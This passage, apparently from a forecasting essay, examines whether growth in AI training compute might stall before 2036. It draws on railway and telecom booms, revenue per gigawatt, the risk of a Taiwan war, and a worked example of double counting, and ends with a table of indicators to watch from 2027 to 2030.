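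Forecasters have also predicted slowdowns too early. In 2022, Georgetown University's CSET warned that the growth in training compute could not last and that the slowdown "may have already begun". It cited the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of training very large models. GPT-4 appeared the next year with more than sixty times the training compute of GPT-3. The research firm Omdia, whose forecast appears in UKTIN's *Omdia: AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029*, expected growth to weaken in 2026, but SemiAnalysis now puts spending on AI chips at $392 billion for that year. People who expect a slowdown still give cost and chip supply among their main reasons. They will be right eventually, but this record is a good reason not to put the chance of a long stall much above 20 percent.

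Sevilla and Edelman compare AI to British railways and the internet boom, when investors also had little idea how much to spend on a new technology. British railway investment peaked in 1847 at around 7 percent of national income and had fallen by more than half by 1850. But lines already under construction kept opening, and the network more than doubled between 1845 and 1850, to about 6,000 miles. American telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. Much of the fibre they had laid sat unused for years, which made capacity cheap for later companies.

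In both cases spending fell steeply and stayed below its peak for at least a decade. This is why the estimated probability of a long stall is as high as half that of a two-year one. If an AI bust began around 2030, spending could easily still be below its peak in 2036.

However, the capacity left behind would be less durable than rails or fibre, which last for decades. Companies replace servers after about six years, so by 2036 many of the chips bought before a bust in 2030 would be worn out or outdated. But the buildings, power plants and grid connections, which take longest to build, would survive. A company could refill an empty data centre with new chips in about six months, so compute could recover faster from a bust than it grew before one.

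### Why a stall is likelier if AI disappoints

Investment in compute tends to follow revenue. Edelman's very approximate rule is that investors put about ten times a field's yearly revenue into it each year. The leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, so the rule implies $1 trillion a year of investment, close to what the largest data-centre owners are spending in 2026. If revenue tripled in each of the next two years, the rule would imply $9 trillion, far more than suppliers could turn into working data centres. Growth would then depend mainly on the supply of turbines and wafers, rather than on money. If revenue stayed at $100 billion, investors would have no reason to spend more than they do now.

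The same holds for revenue per gigawatt at a single project. JPMorgan's $7 trillion for 151 gigawatts works out to a construction cost of about $46 billion per gigawatt. According to a September report on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, the bank's analysts assumed that an AI company could earn $20 billion to $40 billion a year from a gigawatt, up from about $10 billion in 2025. At $10 billion a year, revenue would take almost five years, most of a server's working life, to match the construction cost, even before paying for electricity and staff. At $40 billion, it would take little more than a year, and investors would want to build as fast as suppliers allowed.

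The essay on lead times suggests that AI could also speed up construction, through better project design and the use of robots, though it calls this very speculative. If AI did so, the physical limits would be weaker in the cases where transformative AI was already close.

A stall caused by regulation could instead be a sign that AI is powerful, because governments are more likely to regulate AI tightly if it is taking people's jobs or causing disasters than if it is mildly disappointing. Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030 lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for compute to depart from its trend, alongside investor sentiment, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. But disappointing revenue seems a more likely cause of a long stall than regulation, because most governments also want the economic and military advantages of AI.

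A war over Taiwan is the clearest possible cause of a freeze, and it could happen whether or not AI had succeeded. 80,000 Hours cites a February 2025 Metaculus forecast of a 25 percent chance of an invasion before 2030. It expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips, but that new American factories could restore some supply within a couple of years. Governments might also respond to a war by investing heavily in AI.

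The Metaculus figure works out to about 6 percent a year, or 30 percent over the six years after 2030. But the forecast is old, nearly two years have passed without an invasion, and more chip production will have moved abroad by 2030, so a 10 percent chance of a short freeze is more reasonable. A freeze would last six years only if the rebuilding also failed or there were a lasting international ban. Even during a freeze, companies could keep enlarging their training runs for a while by using more of the chips they already had.

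### An illustration of double counting

Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, and a forecaster considers two scenarios equally likely. In one, AI is earning a lot of money and improving quickly. In the other, AI has disappointed. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| | AI is earning well | AI has disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a stall | 10% | 50% |
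| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 if compute keeps growing | 50% | 6% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 in a stall | 40% | 3% |

The overall chance of a stall is 30 percent. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 9 percent if a stall happens and 34 percent if it doesn't. A stall seems to lower the chance by 25 percentage points, and a forecast below ten percent seems to confirm the claim that a slowdown would make transformative AI by 2036 unlikely.

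Most of that difference arises because AI has disappointed in five out of six cases where a stall happens, and transformative AI was already unlikely in those cases. If a stall occurred in both scenarios for an unrelated reason, such as a war, the chance of transformative AI would be 21.5 percent, compared with 28 percent if compute kept growing in both. The stall itself therefore lowers the chance by 6.5 percentage points, which leaves the forecast at more than twice the threshold.

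Someone who overlooks this can easily count disappointing AI twice. Suppose a forecaster starts from 28 percent, which already gives half the weight to disappointing AI. To allow for a 30 percent chance of a stall, the forecaster uses 9 percent if there is a stall and 28 percent otherwise, which gives about 22 percent. The correct answer is about 27 percent, so the risk of a stall should lower the forecast in this example by little more than one point.

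The size of the error depends on how strongly AI's success affects funding. If a stall were equally likely in both scenarios, there would be no double counting, and a stall would lower the chance of transformative AI only through its effect on compute.

### What to watch from 2027 to 2030

Because factories and power plants take years to build, much of what will limit compute in the early 2030s should be visible before 2031.

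| When | What to check | Points to continued growth | Points to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | World stock of AI chips | Well above 100 million H100-equivalents | Below 100 million |
| January 2028 | The largest data centre | Hyperion has about 3.7 million H100-equivalents | Meta cuts its planned size |
| During 2028 | Capital spending plans | Growth of 20 percent or more | Several large owners plan flat or lower budgets |
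| 2027 to 2028 | Chip factories and lithography machines | Chipmakers start new factories | Chipmakers postpone factories and cancel machines |
| 2027 to 2029 | Gas turbines and grid connections | Turbine makers expand, and data centres sign firm connection agreements | Buyers give up delivery slots and places in the queue |
| 2029 | Gigawatt-scale sites under construction | More than in 2027 | Fewer than in 2027 |
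| End of 2030 | The largest training run | 10^29 FLOP or more | About 10^28 FLOP |

The 100 million mark comes from Dean, who forecast that the world would reach it by the end of 2027. It should be easy to reach, because if sales grow 2.5x in 2026 and spending then stays flat in 2027, better chips alone would bring the total to about 100 million. A smaller stock would therefore suggest that spending had already stopped growing.

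Capital spending plans for 2028 will test the banks' forecasts. Growth of more than 20 percent would far exceed what UBS and Morgan Stanley expect. A single flat quarter would be weak evidence of a stall, since companies often receive chips and buildings in large batches. JPMorgan's $7 trillion figure implies about 30 gigawatts of new data centres a year from 2027 to 2031, so much faster construction would also count against a stall.

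Work on a new chip factory has to begin by about 2027 or 2028 for it to start production in 2032. JPMorgan's analysts expect chipmaking equipment to become the supply chain's main bottleneck around 2027. Europe 2031 assumes about 700 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to use around 400 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast needs. Machine orders well below that path would be a sign of slower compute growth in the 2030s, even if AI companies were still raising plenty of money.

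Large gas turbines have long delivery times, so orders placed in 2027 and 2028 will largely determine how much new gas power is available in the early 2030s. Signed grid connection agreements with deposits are more informative than applications, many of which are speculative. Gigawatt-scale sites under construction in 2029 will be a good guide to capacity in 2031.

Sevilla and Edelman expected the largest training run of 2030 to reach about 10^29 FLOP. That would mean growth of about 2.6x a year from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025, already a clear slowdown from 5x a year. A largest run of 10^28 FLOP would mean growth of only about 1.7x a year. The size of the largest run is the least reliable sign in the table, because companies may not publish the figures and may prefer to spend their compute on experiments and post-training.

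Chip rents and revenue per gigawatt can help distinguish a shortage of supply from a loss of confidence in AI. If rents rise while data centres open late, suppliers are holding back companies that still want to grow, and the slowdown is little evidence of how close transformative AI is. If rents and revenue per gigawatt both fall for a year or more while data centres open on time, AI is probably earning less than investors hoped. A forecaster should then lower their probability of transformative AI by 2036 because of the weak earnings, and lower it only slightly further because of the lost compute.
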